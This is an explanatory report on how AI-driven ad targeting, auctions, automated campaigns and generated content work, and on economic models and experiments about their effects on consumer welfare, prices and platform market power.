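# How AI-driven personalised advertising and generated content affect consumer welfare and market power

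## What are personalised ads and generated content, and how do ads reach a buyer?

Personalised advertising, or targeted advertising, uses data about a person's behaviour, traits or inferred interests to choose which ads to show them. For example, someone who looks at running shoes on one website may then see ads for running shoes on another. Contextual advertising chooses ads based on the page a person is viewing or the query they entered, regardless of who they are, so anyone who searches for "pizza delivery" may see an ad for a pizzeria. Generated content is text, images, audio or video that a generative AI model produces. It includes ads, product descriptions, reviews, songs and books.

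Advertising pays for many free online services. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported $59.4 billion of ad revenue for three months and 3.6 billion people using its apps each day (*Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Economists disagree about whether consumers gain from this arrangement. A well-chosen ad can lead a buyer to a better or cheaper product, but the data used to choose it can also help a seller find the people who will pay most. A platform that holds more data than its rivals may also be hard to displace. Generative AI lowers the cost of making ads and much of the media around them, which could help small sellers, flood shoppers with poor material, or both.

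*AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, divides the history of online advertising into phases. At first, advertisers dealt directly with website publishers. Programmatic advertising followed, in which software buys and sells ad space automatically. The phase now beginning adds large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and AI agents that can plan and run a campaign with little supervision. The older systems are still in use beneath the new ones, so an account of how an ad reaches a buyer has to start with them.

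### Data and prediction

A platform first gathers data about its users. Facebook's overview of its ad system, as summarised by Social Media Today, lists age and gender, actions such as liking a page or clicking an ad, and information that advertisers already hold about their audience. Platforms also receive off-site data, which covers what their users do on other companies' sites and apps. LLMs have made the record of activity on the platform more detailed. By mid-2026 Meta was using an LLM to label the topic, tone and other features of every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels (its short videos).

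Advertisers do not normally see these records. Writing as Facebook's vice president for ads, Goldman (2018) said in *Hard Questions* that the company does not tell advertisers who its users are or sell their information. Under that promise, advertisers pay to reach people the platform selects. This keeps users' information from advertisers, but it also makes advertisers depend on the platform's data.

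Next, each time an ad space opens on someone's screen, the platform predicts how likely that person is to click on, or buy from, each ad that could fill it. Scoring every ad in full would take too long, so Meta works in two stages, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A system named Andromeda cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands while the page loads, and a second model, GEM, ranks those that remain. In 2026 Meta began to use LLMs to choose ads too. Its Generative Recommender considers the ads' content and the user's preferences together to predict the best ad, instead of scoring each ad separately.

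### The auction

Advertisers then compete for the space. Suppose advertiser A bids $20 for each sale, and the platform predicts that 0.1% of views of A's ad will lead to one. Advertiser B bids only $8 per sale, but the predicted sale rate for B's ad is 0.5%. To compare them, the platform turns both bids into a value per thousand views:

- A: $20 × 0.001 × 1,000 = $20 per thousand views
- B: $8 × 0.005 × 1,000 = $40 per thousand views

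B wins, although B's bid per sale is less than half of A's. Under a second-price rule, the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up, so B pays $20 per thousand views. A thousand views should bring five sales, so B pays $4 per sale, half its bid.

Without data about the viewer, the platform can only assume a sale rate of 0.1% for both A and B. A's bid is then worth $20 per thousand views and B's is worth $8. A wins and pays $8, and a thousand views bring one sale instead of five. In this example, better prediction raises the platform's revenue from $8 to $20 per thousand views and shows the viewer a more useful ad. With other numbers, better prediction can lower revenue. If the data show that only one advertiser is a good match for a viewer, that advertiser has no close runner-up and may pay very little.

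Real auctions follow this logic with additions. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes an "effective bid" that combines the advertiser's bid with the probability of the result it wants, and puts the actual cost per result at usually around or below the bid. An older Facebook document, *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, gives the ranking formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + user value

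"User value" covers the quality of the ad, the experience after the click, how people react to the ad and how often they have already seen it. If user value added $25 per thousand views to A's total and nothing to B's, A would win by $45 to $40. A platform has a commercial reason to include user value, since bad ads drive users away, but it alone decides how much weight to give it.

Google's search ads work in a similar way, starting from the query. According to Google's *The ad auction*, when someone searches for "pizza delivery", for example, the system finds ads with matching keywords, drops those that are ineligible (such as an ad aimed at another country) or low in quality, and orders the rest by Ad Rank. Ad Rank combines the bid with the quality of the ad and its landing page, the context of the search and some other factors. The winner of a position generally pays the minimum Google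 requires to beat the ad ranked just below. Some advertisers pay per click and others per thousand views. OpenAI offers both options for the ads it has begun to place in ChatGPT. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes OpenAI's auction as a second-price auction that weights bids by relevance to the conversation. The ads are mainly contextual, though past chats can also personalise them.

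Independent websites and apps often sell their ad space through an ad exchange, a marketplace that auctions it in real time. Google also runs one.

### Display and measurement

When the winning ad appears on the screen, the platform records what happens next. Clicks are easy to count, but a sale usually takes place on the advertiser's own site, so the platform has to connect the buyer with the person who saw the ad. Platforms once made many of these matches using identifiers built into phones. In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which, according to PPC Land, removed most of the device-level identifiers Meta had used. Meta now uses statistical estimates in place of the missing matches. The platform reports the results to the advertiser and uses them in its next round of predictions.

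Platforms credit sales to ads through attribution, a set of rules that typically assigns a sale to an ad the buyer recently saw or clicked. Attribution cannot establish that the ad caused the sale, because a system that is good at finding likely buyers will find many people who were about to buy anyway. PPC Land cites one test of Meta's automated campaigns in which the ads caused only 17% of the conversions (purchases or other results the advertiser wanted) that Meta's attribution had reported. This was a single test, and the share surely varies from one advertiser to another.

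### Three uses of AI

AI now does three different jobs in advertising, and they can affect buyers in different ways.

Machine learning was predicting who would respond to an ad long before chatbots existed. These predictions change which offers a person sees, and LLMs have recently improved them. Meta credited new prediction models with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% increase in conversions in the second quarter of 2026.

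Generative AI produces the ad. A seller can supply a few photographs and receive many versions, with different text, backgrounds and formats. By July 2026, more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's tools for this. The effect on buyers depends on whether the extra ads inform them or only persuade them, and on who keeps the savings from making ads this way.

The newest use of AI in advertising is talking with buyers. More than 1 million businesses use Meta's chat agents each week to answer customers or complete sales. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, has a WhatsApp agent that guides customers from choosing a vehicle to paying in a single conversation. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT also recommend products, and some now carry ads. Shoppers who ask a chatbot for advice may rely on its answer more than they would on a banner ad.

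### Automated campaigns

Automated campaigns combine prediction and production. The advertiser sets a goal and a budget, and the platform does most of the remaining work. Meta sells these campaigns as Advantage+, and Google launched its equivalent, Performance Max, in 2021.

According to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, an advertiser who wants a fully automated campaign must give Meta's system control over budget, audience and placement. The advertiser sets one budget for the whole campaign, and the system can move money between groups of ads. The audience must stay broad, so any age range or gender the advertiser enters can serve only as a suggestion. The campaign itself cannot exclude any placement, such as a particular app or feed. If the advertiser restricts any of the three, the whole campaign loses its automated status.

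According to PPC Land, the annual revenue rate of these campaigns grew from roughly $20 billion at the end of 2024 to $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Meta reported an annual rate of more than $75 billion for the second quarter of 2026, nearly a third of its annualised ad revenue for that quarter. The campaigns appeal to small firms because they no longer need a specialist to choose audiences and set bids. Automation is also spreading to account management. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*, reported that Meta's business assistant was gaining the ability to create ad material, update targeting and change a budget.

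Advertisers have lost some control over who sees their ads and where the ads appear. In January 2025, Meta removed the option to exclude people by detailed interests, and in August 2026 some advertisers reported that the control over placements was disappearing too. They could instead lower their bid for an unwanted placement by up to 90%, which makes an ad there less likely but does not rule it out. Meta defends automatic placement by saying that it lowers the cost per result by 11.7% on average.

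Sometimes the AI changes an ad that people have already designed. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports that the online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had enrolled the business in a generative feature. According to the trade magazine Adweek, new contract terms make advertisers "solely responsible" for such changes from 30 October 2026, even where Meta switched the feature on. Rijo could not check this against Meta's own text. Most advertisers kept buying ads. They may have no comparable place to advertise, or the ads may still earn more than they cost.

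### Sales, consumer surplus and market power

Consumer surplus is the most a buyer would have paid minus the price they did pay, added up over all buyers. Someone who would have paid $50 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $30 has a surplus of $20. Consumer welfare is broader and also includes quality, choice, time spent and privacy, where researchers can measure them. Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level. For example, the only petrol station on a long stretch of motorway can charge extra and still sell its fuel.

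An advertising platform can hold market power over both its users and its advertisers. Users pay no money, so power over them would appear as lower quality, weaker privacy or a higher ad load (the share of what they see that is advertising). Power over advertisers would appear as higher ad prices. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more per ad on average. Neither increase alone shows whether Meta has market power. Meta attributed the rise in volume to more users and more use as well as to changes in ad load, and the rise in price partly to ads that perform better. If an ad costs 12% more to show but brings 15% more sales, the advertiser pays slightly less per sale than before.

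Clicks and sales are poor measures of consumer welfare for a related reason. Suppose B's five sales in the auction example were for $30 each. One buyer would have bought the item anyway, so the ad changed nothing. Two switched from a rival's near-identical product at the same price, so B gains $60 in revenue, the rival loses $60, and the buyers are no better or worse off. The fourth had never heard of the product, values it at $50 and gains $20. The fifth bought on impulse, finds it worth only $10 to them and loses $20. B's report shows five sales and $150 of revenue, even though the buyers' combined gain from the ad is zero.

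The impulse purchase also shows a weakness of consumer surplus as a measure. The buyer was willing to pay at least $30 at the time, so an economist who looked only at the purchase would record no loss. When an ad misleads people or catches them at a weak moment, their willingness to pay overstates the benefit they get, so researchers need other evidence, such as returns, complaints or later surveys.

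### Two ways to measure an effect

Much of the better evidence on advertising comes from two research designs. One is the randomised field experiment, in which researchers assign real users or shoppers to different conditions by chance. Suppose 100,000 people see a company's ads and 600 of them buy, while 100,000 others see none and 500 buy. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the ads caused about 100 purchases, give or take random variation. Many tests that platforms publicise instead compare one kind of campaign with another. Meta launched its automated shopping campaigns in 2022 with 15 such tests, which showed a 12% lower cost per purchase than advertisers' usual campaigns. This result helps an advertiser choose between the two, but it cannot show how many buyers would have bought without any ads.

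Experiments also tend to miss effects on the whole market. If targeting leads sellers to raise prices for everybody, the treatment and control groups both pay the higher price, so comparing them doesn't reveal the increase.

A before-and-after comparison with a control group, which economists call difference-in-differences, can sometimes catch such effects. If a country restricts targeted ads and prices there rise by 5% over the next year, while prices in a similar country without the restriction rise by 3%, the estimated effect is the difference, 2 percentage points. Apple's 2021 change can be studied the same way because it affected iPhones but not Android phones. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the change. Nobody can fully test this, but researchers usually check whether the two moved together in earlier years. Even then, a tax rise or a new competitor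 that arrives in only one of the countries around the time of the restriction can bias the estimate.

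## In theory, does better targeting raise or lower prices?

In theory, better targeting can lower prices by helping buyers find cheaper products, or raise them by helping sellers find the people who will pay most. Economists disagree partly about how an ad affects the person who sees it, a debate that began long before the internet.

### Information or persuasion

On the informative view, an ad tells people that a product exists, what it does or what it costs. Ozga (1960) and Stigler (1961) started from the fact that buyers need time to find these things out. If shoppers don't know what other shops charge, each shop can keep its price up. An ad showing a lower price saves them the search and forces the other shops to respond. Nelson (1974) extended the argument to ads that contain almost no facts. A seller who expects buyers to come back has more reason to pay for a big campaign than one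 whose product will disappoint, so the spending is a clue to quality. Entrants gain most on this view, because customers already know the established firms. Targeting should help entrants further, since they can spend a small budget on likely buyers.

The persuasive view is older and more critical of advertising. Robinson (1933) described advertisers as "playing upon the mind with studied skill", and Kaldor (1950) and Galbraith (1958) developed similar criticisms. In this view, an ad raises what people will pay for a brand without improving the product. People attached to a brand are also slower to switch when a rival cuts its price, so all the sellers can charge more, and an entrant must spend heavily to win those customers over. Kaldor thought the difference between informing and persuading was one of degree, which seems right for most ads.

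Stigler and Becker (1977) and Becker and Murphy (1993) instead treated a persuasive ad as making the product more enjoyable, as when a runner gets more pleasure from shoes that a favourite athlete wears. If they are right, the extra willingness to pay reflects a real benefit.

### A market of ten buyers

Targeting can raise prices even when ads do nothing except inform. Suppose ten people might buy a product that costs nothing to make. Five value it at $10 and five at $6. Only people who see an ad can buy, each person reached costs the seller $3, and the seller has to charge everyone the same price. (Charging people different prices is a separate practice with its own evidence.)

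Without targeting, the seller pays $30 to reach all ten people. A price of $6 brings in $60 and a price of $10 brings in $50, so the seller charges $6 and makes $30 in profit. The five people who would have paid $10 save $4 each, which gives buyers a total surplus of $20.

If the seller can now target only the five high valuers, it spends $15 to reach them and earns $50 by charging $10 each, for a profit of $35. Selling to the other five as well would add $15 after ad costs, but the seller would lose $20 by cutting the price by $4 for the first five. It therefore raises the price to $10, and buyers' surplus falls to zero. The combined gain of seller and buyers drops from $50 to $35, because five people who valued the product at more than the cost of reaching them no longer get it.

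Targeting looks better when ads cost more. At $7 per person, reaching all ten people costs $70, more than the seller can earn at either price, so a seller who can't target stays out of the market. Reaching only the five high valuers costs $35 and leaves a profit of $15. Targeting therefore creates the market, although the seller still takes the whole gain in this example. Buyers would share in the gain if the five had slightly different values, say from $10 to $14, because a single price of $10 would be less than most of them were willing to pay.

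### Two sellers and the comparison shoppers

The ten buyers faced a monopolist, but targeting can also raise profits when firms compete. *The Targeting of Advertising* (Iyer, Soberman and Villas-Boas, 2005) models a market in which some people strongly prefer one of the competing products, while comparison shoppers buy from whichever seller is cheaper. In the model, firms that can target advertise more to people who already prefer their product and less to comparison shoppers. This makes the firms behave as if their products were more different than they are, and their profits rise.

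A numerical example shows why. Two sellers each have four loyal customers, and four other people compare prices. All twelve people value the product at $10. The product costs nothing to make, and reaching a person with an ad costs $3. Each seller sets one price without knowing what the other will do.

Without targeting, each seller pays $36 to reach everyone. A seller can guarantee revenue of $40 by charging its four loyal customers $10 each. If it cuts its price and wins the shoppers as well, it sells to eight people, but it earns more than $40 only if the price is above $5. Neither seller can settle on a fixed price because the other would undercut it, so both vary their prices between $5 and $10, much as shops do with sales. The average price is $6.93.

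With targeting, a seller can save $12 by not advertising to the shoppers. But if neither seller advertised to them, either could win all four at $10 by doing so. In equilibrium, each seller therefore advertises to them 70% of the time, at prices of $6.50 or more, and otherwise charges its loyal customers the full $10. The average price rises to about $8.60. Each seller's profit rises from $4 to $28, with $15.60 of the increase coming from lower ad spending and $8.40 from higher revenue. Buyers' combined surplus falls from $40 to just under $20.

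Unlike in the ten-buyer market, the total gain rises here, from $48 to about $76, because the sellers stop paying to reach each other's loyal customers. Targeting therefore makes this market more efficient, but it leaves buyers worse off.

The result depends on each seller having loyal customers, because a price cut would put the income from them at risk. An entrant with no loyal customers has no such income to protect and would benefit from cheap access to comparison shoppers. The informative view can therefore be right to be optimistic about entrants, even in a market where established sellers use targeting to avoid competing with each other.

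### A platform between buyers and sellers

Sellers in these examples choose their own audiences, but in Meta's and Google's automated campaigns, the platform does much of the choosing. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) cites estimates that such campaigns generate over 80% of digital advertising. The paper models a single platform that knows how much each buyer would value each seller's products, while buyers have only a rough idea. Every seller pays the platform a fixed advertising budget, and the platform shows each buyer one ad, for the product that creates the most value. Some people shop on the platform, and the rest go straight to a seller's own shop or website.

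The important constraint is showrooming, which means finding a product in one place and buying it in another. A person who sees an ad on the platform can always check the seller's own site, so the seller must make the advertised offer at least as good as the one there. A generous offer on the site therefore costs the seller more, because it also limits what the seller can charge on the platform.

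Bergemann and Bonatti illustrate this with one seller and two kinds of buyer. Suppose half the buyers would pay $3 for each unit of quality and half would pay $4, and a product of quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to make. On the site, the seller cannot tell who is who and offers a basic and a premium version. Someone willing to pay for premium could pick the basic version instead, so the premium price has to leave that person some surplus, and a worse basic version makes the temptation smaller. If λ is the share of buyers who shop through the platform, the seller's best choice is:

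basic quality = low value − (high valuers ÷ low valuers) × (high value − low value) ÷ (1 − λ)

When the formula gives zero or less, the seller drops the basic version from the site. With the numbers above it becomes 3 − 1 ÷ (1 − λ), and the outcomes are:

| Share of buyers on the platform | Basic quality on the seller's site | Premium price | High valuer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $14 | $2 |
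| Half | 1 | $15 | $1 |
| Two thirds | Not offered | $16 | $0 |

The premium product is the same in every row, but its price rises both on and off the platform because the seller has more platform sales to protect. Low valuers on the platform get a product of quality 3, which is better than the site would offer them, but they pay the full $9 it is worth to them.

Buyers in this small example already know what they want, so the platform cannot improve their choices, but it can in the full model, which has several sellers. Buyers there understand that the ad shows their best match. Even a tiny search cost deters them from looking further, so they compare the ad only with the same seller's own site, and each seller ends up competing with itself.

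A given level of quality then costs less on the platform than off it, and people on the platform do better on average than people who shop elsewhere. Part of this gap exists because sellers now offer worse deals on their own sites, so neither comparison shows that the platform has made buyers better off. As more people join the platform, a buyer with any given taste gets the same surplus or less, and that surplus falls to zero as the platform's share approaches 100%. Each buyer can have a good reason to join even if all buyers would have been better off without the platform.

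Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu (2023), in *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?*, found a related result for sellers with one product each. Advertisers raise their prices off the platform so that they can compete harder on it. Under the arrangement that earns the platform the most, off-platform customers, who may never use the platform, pay for its ads through higher prices.

Bergemann and Bonatti also tried changing what people know:

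- If buyers learn their true value for every seller's products, prices stay the same, but the platform has to charge sellers less, because it can no longer steer buyers away from a seller who refuses to pay.
- If the platform also lists every seller's off-platform products and prices in unpaid links, sellers have to compete with one another, and prices fall both on the platform and off it.
- If the platform targets groups of people who rank the sellers in the same order, and keeps each person's exact willingness to pay from the sellers, buyers gain at the platform's expense.

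These results come from a model in which a single platform has no rivals and off-platform sellers can behave like monopolists. Bergemann and Bonatti say that more competition off the platform would make the model harder to solve but would not remove the incentive to raise prices there. How the platform charges does matter. If it took a commission on each sale, as Amazon does, sellers would want some customers to buy elsewhere, and the platform would have to require sellers to offer their lowest price on its own pages.

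### Ads that change what people will pay

In Bergemann and Bonatti's model, ads are truthful. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models the opposite case, in which ads carry no information and only raise willingness to pay. A single seller charges everyone the same price. Whoever runs the advertising knows each person's initial willingness to pay and can raise it by any amount, at a cost that grows faster than the increase.

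In dollar terms, the main example assumes that the most people would pay for a product is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and that the product costs nothing to make. Using ads to raise the amount one person would pay by $10 costs the seller $2, and raising it by $20 costs $8. Without ads, the seller charges $50 and half the people buy. If ads must raise the amount by the same sum for everyone, the most profitable increase is about $14, and the price rises to $57.

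With targeting, the seller charges $82. A price that high would normally lose too many customers, but the seller can now find everyone with a value between $18 and $82 and use ads to raise each person's value to exactly $82, spending nothing on people who would buy anyway. It doesn't advertise to people with values below $18, because persuading them costs more than the sale brings in. Profit after ad costs is about $50 per person in the market, compared with $25 without ads and $29 with uniform ones.

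Whether buyers have lost depends on whether we judge by their tastes before or after they saw the ads. Suppose a buyer valued the product at $50 before seeing the ads, valued it at $82 afterwards, and paid $82. The buyer lost $32 by the original tastes but broke even by the new ones. The table shows the average surplus per person under both measures, and adds a case in which someone runs the ads to benefit buyers, judged by their original tastes.

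| Advertising | Price | Share who buy | Surplus by tastes before ads | Surplus by tastes after ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 50% | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Uniform, run by the seller | $57 | 57% | $8 | $16 |
| Targeted, run by the seller | $82 | 82% | −$19 | $2 |
| Targeted, run for buyers | $27 | 94% | $25 | $27 |

Whether uniform ads help or harm buyers depends on which tastes are used to measure their surplus. The ads reduce that surplus by about a third if persuasion is seen as manipulation, but increase it on Becker and Murphy's view. Purchase data cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same purchases.

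The dispute matters much less for targeted ads that the seller controls, because buyers do worse than with no ads on either measure, even though far more of them buy. People who would have bought anyway pay $82 instead of $50 and get nothing from the ads, since a seller has no reason to spend money advertising to customers who are already willing to pay. Dai and Koh show that the price ranking holds whenever high values are no more common than low ones, and their simulations with other patterns of demand gave the same ranking.

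Surprisingly, the same technology leads to a lower price in the last row of the table. The ads go to people who value the product fairly little and raise their valuations only to about $27. So many people will now buy at $27 that the seller earns as much at that price as at $50 and has no reason to charge more. Most buyers benefit from the lower price, but those whom the ads persuaded lose, because they pay more than the product was originally worth to them.

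A ban on targeting would bring back the uniform ads. Judged by original tastes, that is a big improvement on −$19 but still worse than no advertising. Dai and Koh find that a regulator could do better by limiting both whom the seller may target and how far the ads may persuade them. But the regulator would need to know how much each group values the product, and probably nobody outside the platform does.

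They also let the advertiser choose how much true information to give. A profit-seeking seller would tell buyers nothing about whether the product suits them and rely wholly on persuasion. An adviser who cared about buyers' original tastes would use no persuasion and give only some of the information, since partial information can hold the price down. Real sellers cannot keep buyers this uninformed, because buyers read reviews and talk to each other. The model also has only one seller, whereas a rival could advertise too or undercut a price of $82.

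### Products that look better than they are

Dai and Koh leave open how an ad changes someone's mind. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models one way this could happen. Some poor products are "glossy", meaning that they make a good first impression. The paper's example is mobile games that have attractive graphics and easy early wins but later press players to pay for extras. A platform that has watched thousands of similar people can predict which products will be glossy for a new user.

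In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good or worthless, and the user learns which by using it. A worthless product's faults normally show after a while, but if the product is glossy, they stay hidden until the gloss wears off. Users know that glossy products exist but don't realise that the platform can identify them, so they infer nothing from its choice of what to offer. The platform charges whatever the user currently believes the product is worth.

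Suppose a good product is worth $100 to the user and a poor one is worth nothing. The user thinks products A and B each have a 50% chance of being good, so the platform can charge $50 for either. Suppose also that one in five poor products is glossy, that no good product is, and that the platform's data show B is glossy and A is not. B is therefore poor, while A's chance of being good rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. The user pays $50 either way, but A is worth about $56 on average and B is worth nothing.

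The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the user soon discovers the truth about B and stops paying, so the platform earns more by offering A, and its data help the user. If the gloss lasts, the user sees no bad news about B and grows more confident, and the price can climb from $50 towards $83. The platform then prefers B, and its data harm the user. The platform's profit rises in both cases, so higher profit doesn't show whether users have gained.

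More products can make this worse. In the example, each product has a 10% chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy is 27% with three products and 88% with twenty. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss lasts a long time and products look about equally good to the user, adding products lowers the user's expected welfare once there are enough of them. A larger catalogue can hurt users here because the platform, rather than the user, picks from it.

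The model's weakest assumption is that users never realise they are being manipulated. If they did, they could treat any departure from the product they rated highest as a warning, and the platform could no longer use its advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether manipulation would persist once people got used to it. The model also leaves out the direct information about true quality that real platforms get from returns and repeat purchases. With that information, the platform could help users in more ways if it chose to.

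### What decides the direction

Competition lowers prices only if buyers see competing offers. In the market with comparison shoppers, the two untargeted sellers always reached the same four people. With targeting, both sellers reached those people only 49% of the time, although the number of sellers was the same. The number of advertisers is therefore a poor measure of how hard they compete. It would be more useful to know how often the same person sees two close substitutes with their prices, and whether a platform also shows unpaid results that let people compare.

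Price alone does not determine whether a buyer is better off. If someone values a product at $6, learns from an ad that it is worth $10 to them, and buys it for $8, they are $2 better off. Someone who pays $5 for a useless product loses $5. The effect of an ad depends on whether it brings the buyer's estimate of the product's value closer to the truth and, if it does not, how soon the buyer can find out. Buyers notice a badly made phone case within weeks but may never discover that a food supplement does nothing, so Acemoglu and colleagues' model gives more cause for worry about supplements than about phone cases.

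Who controls the data can matter as much as how precise it is. The same power to target and persuade produced a price of $82 when the seller held it and $27 when it was used on buyers' behalf. A real platform falls between these cases, since sellers pay it but it also needs people to keep using it. Dai and Koh sketch such a platform, whose revenue depends on both how many people join and how much it earns from each. If users can easily leave, the platform has to let them keep some of the surplus. If they have nowhere else to go, that pressure largely disappears, and the platform's interests move closer to those of the sellers.

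## Are users better off with fewer ads, or with untargeted ones?

Looking at ads is part of what people give in exchange for a free service, so economists often treat ad load as a price. About one item in eight in Facebook's main feed is an ad. If that share rises, users see fewer posts for the same amount of scrolling, just as shoppers get less for their money when a shop raises its prices. Two large experiments have measured how much Facebook users mind the ads, and one also tested what happens when people see ads that Facebook chose for somebody else.

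### Years without ads

In 2013 Facebook began keeping ads out of the main feed of a random 0.5% of its users. It assigned people to this group when they opened an account, so they had never seen an ad in their feed. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) examined whether these users valued Facebook more than ordinary users did.

In March and April 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries. Each person received one take-it-or-leave-it offer, set at random between $5 and $100, to deactivate their Facebook account for a month. Respondents knew that some of those who accepted would later get the offer for real, which gave them a reason to answer honestly, so someone who would give up Facebook for $30 but no less should accept $40 and refuse $20. Facebook eventually emailed real offers to 381 people, and 113 of them stayed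 away for the month and collected the money.

The researchers used these answers to estimate the median willingness to accept, the offer that half of users would accept. It was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them. This 90-cent gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from ads lowering Facebook's value by $3.06 a month to ads raising it by $1.25, and the survey could reliably detect only differences of at least $3.18.

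A loss of $3 would be small compared with a value of $32, but it would be close to Facebook's average revenue at the time, which was $3.18 per user per month worldwide. The survey therefore doesn't rule out that ads cost the typical user about as much as Facebook made from the average user. Revenue per user was higher in Europe ($5.12) and in the US and Canada ($16.10), which together include ten of the 13 countries surveyed, so a $3 loss there would probably be less than the ads brought in.

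The result also combines any benefits of ads with their annoyance, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that useful product discoveries may have offset the irritation. In Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?*, Wernerfelt, one of the authors, says the study grew out of the debate about "all these creepy targeted ads". But the experiment removed every ad from the feed and never varied the targeting, so it cannot show whether people would prefer untargeted ads.

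Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, and Wernerfelt had worked there during the research. The other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. But Meta's cooperation let the team sample ordinary users instead of volunteers from a survey panel. Only about 3% of the people who saw the invitation completed the survey, although weighting their answers to match Facebook's users did not change the result. There is also little sign that ads had already driven away the people who hated them most, since the ads group had been on Facebook slightly longer than the no-ads group.

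### Hiding ads and swapping them

In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) varied the number of ads and their targeting separately, without Meta's help. They recruited 1,810 US Facebook users, who installed a browser extension on their computers. The extension recorded their normal use for six weeks and then changed the ads that some of them saw.

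The extension hid most of the ads for one group. For a second group, it replaced ads with ones that Facebook had originally shown to other people, keeping the same number in the same positions. Each group had its own control group. In the second group's control group, the extension replaced each ad with itself, so that side effects such as disabled comments would be the same as in the second group.

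Hiding ads cut the ad load by 82%. People then viewed 9% more posts and comments and spent 6% more time on Facebook, which was only about 40 seconds a day. The increase in time was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in versions that reduced the influence of very heavy users. Dividing the 6% increase by the 82% cut gives an elasticity of about −0.07, which means that a 10% rise in ad load would reduce time on Facebook by about 0.7%. Similarly, in the long-running experiment, people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who had never had them in their feed.

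Swapping the ads reduced clicks on them by 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely a quantity varies). It had no clear effect on active time during the first six weeks, but over 19 weeks active time fell by 13%, or 1.7 minutes a day. The researchers suggest that people gradually learned the ads had become less relevant, and conclude that users may benefit from targeting.

The fall in time spent is less certain than the fall in clicks. A person's habits are similar from day to day, so a hundred days of data from one user provide less information than one day from each of a hundred users. With the stricter correction for this, the long-run fall in time spent was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis, but it remained significant in a version that gave heavy users less weight.

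The swap also probably made ads less relevant than a ban on targeting would. A 20-year-old might have seen an ad picked for a retired homeowner. Without personal data, Facebook could still choose ads with broad appeal or ads related to nearby posts, and advertisers would adapt their campaigns. The researchers also recruited participants through Facebook ads, so everyone in the sample had responded to at least one. Such people may benefit more from well-targeted ads than most users do.

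Neither hiding nor swapping ads significantly changed how much money people would accept to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. With only about 400 to 540 people in each group, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, so they add little to the larger survey's result on ads in general. They are, however, the only direct evidence here on how targeting affects the value people place on Facebook.

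### Different prices for different people

Ad load varies widely between users. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' data from before the ads changed, the average Facebook user had a feed ad load of 12.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. A user one standard deviation above the average therefore had about twice the ad load of a user one standard deviation below it. Lasting differences between users accounted for 67% of the variation in daily ad load, and the shares on X and Reddit were similar.

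A profit-maximising platform has a reason to show some users more ads than others. Suppose two Facebook users each view 100 posts a day and see 10 ads, and Facebook then doubles the load to 20 ads per 100 posts. One user cuts back only to 95 posts and sees 19 ads, while the other cuts back to 40 posts and sees 8. Facebook gains from the first user and loses from the second, so it would show the most ads per post to the people who find it hardest to leave.

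The observed pattern fits this account. Users whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to ads had ad loads nearly 2 percentage points lower. People with many Facebook friends also saw fewer ads, perhaps because their departure would make the service less attractive to others. But ad loads were higher for people who were more valuable to advertisers, and they may also reflect how each person uses the feed. Age was the best predictor the researchers had, yet it explained less than 1% of the variation. Facebook does seem to show some people more ads than others, but the reasons remain partly unclear.

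### Does use measure welfare?

People hardly change their behaviour when ads disappear, which could mean either that they don't mind the ads or that they mind them but have no better alternative. The weak response therefore doesn't show that ads do little harm. Diabetics, for example, keep buying insulin when its price rises, even though the increase harms them.

Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, tried to put a dollar value on the cost of ads. They paid some US users $4 for each hour they cut from their time on Facebook, which reduced use by about 56 minutes a day compared with a control group. They combined this result with newer data on a group of users to whom Facebook shows no ads, which again indicated that ads reduce use by roughly a tenth.

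Before the payments began, participants spent an average of 75 minutes a day on Facebook. For someone at that average, ads reduce use by about 7.5 minutes a day. If losing $4 for each hour of use cuts use by 56 minutes a day, a charge of about 54 cents an hour should cut it by 7.5. Over 75 minutes, that charge adds up to 67 cents. The paper's full calculation gives $0.68 a day, or $19 over four weeks, which is 17% of what Facebook would be worth to users if ads did not reduce its value.

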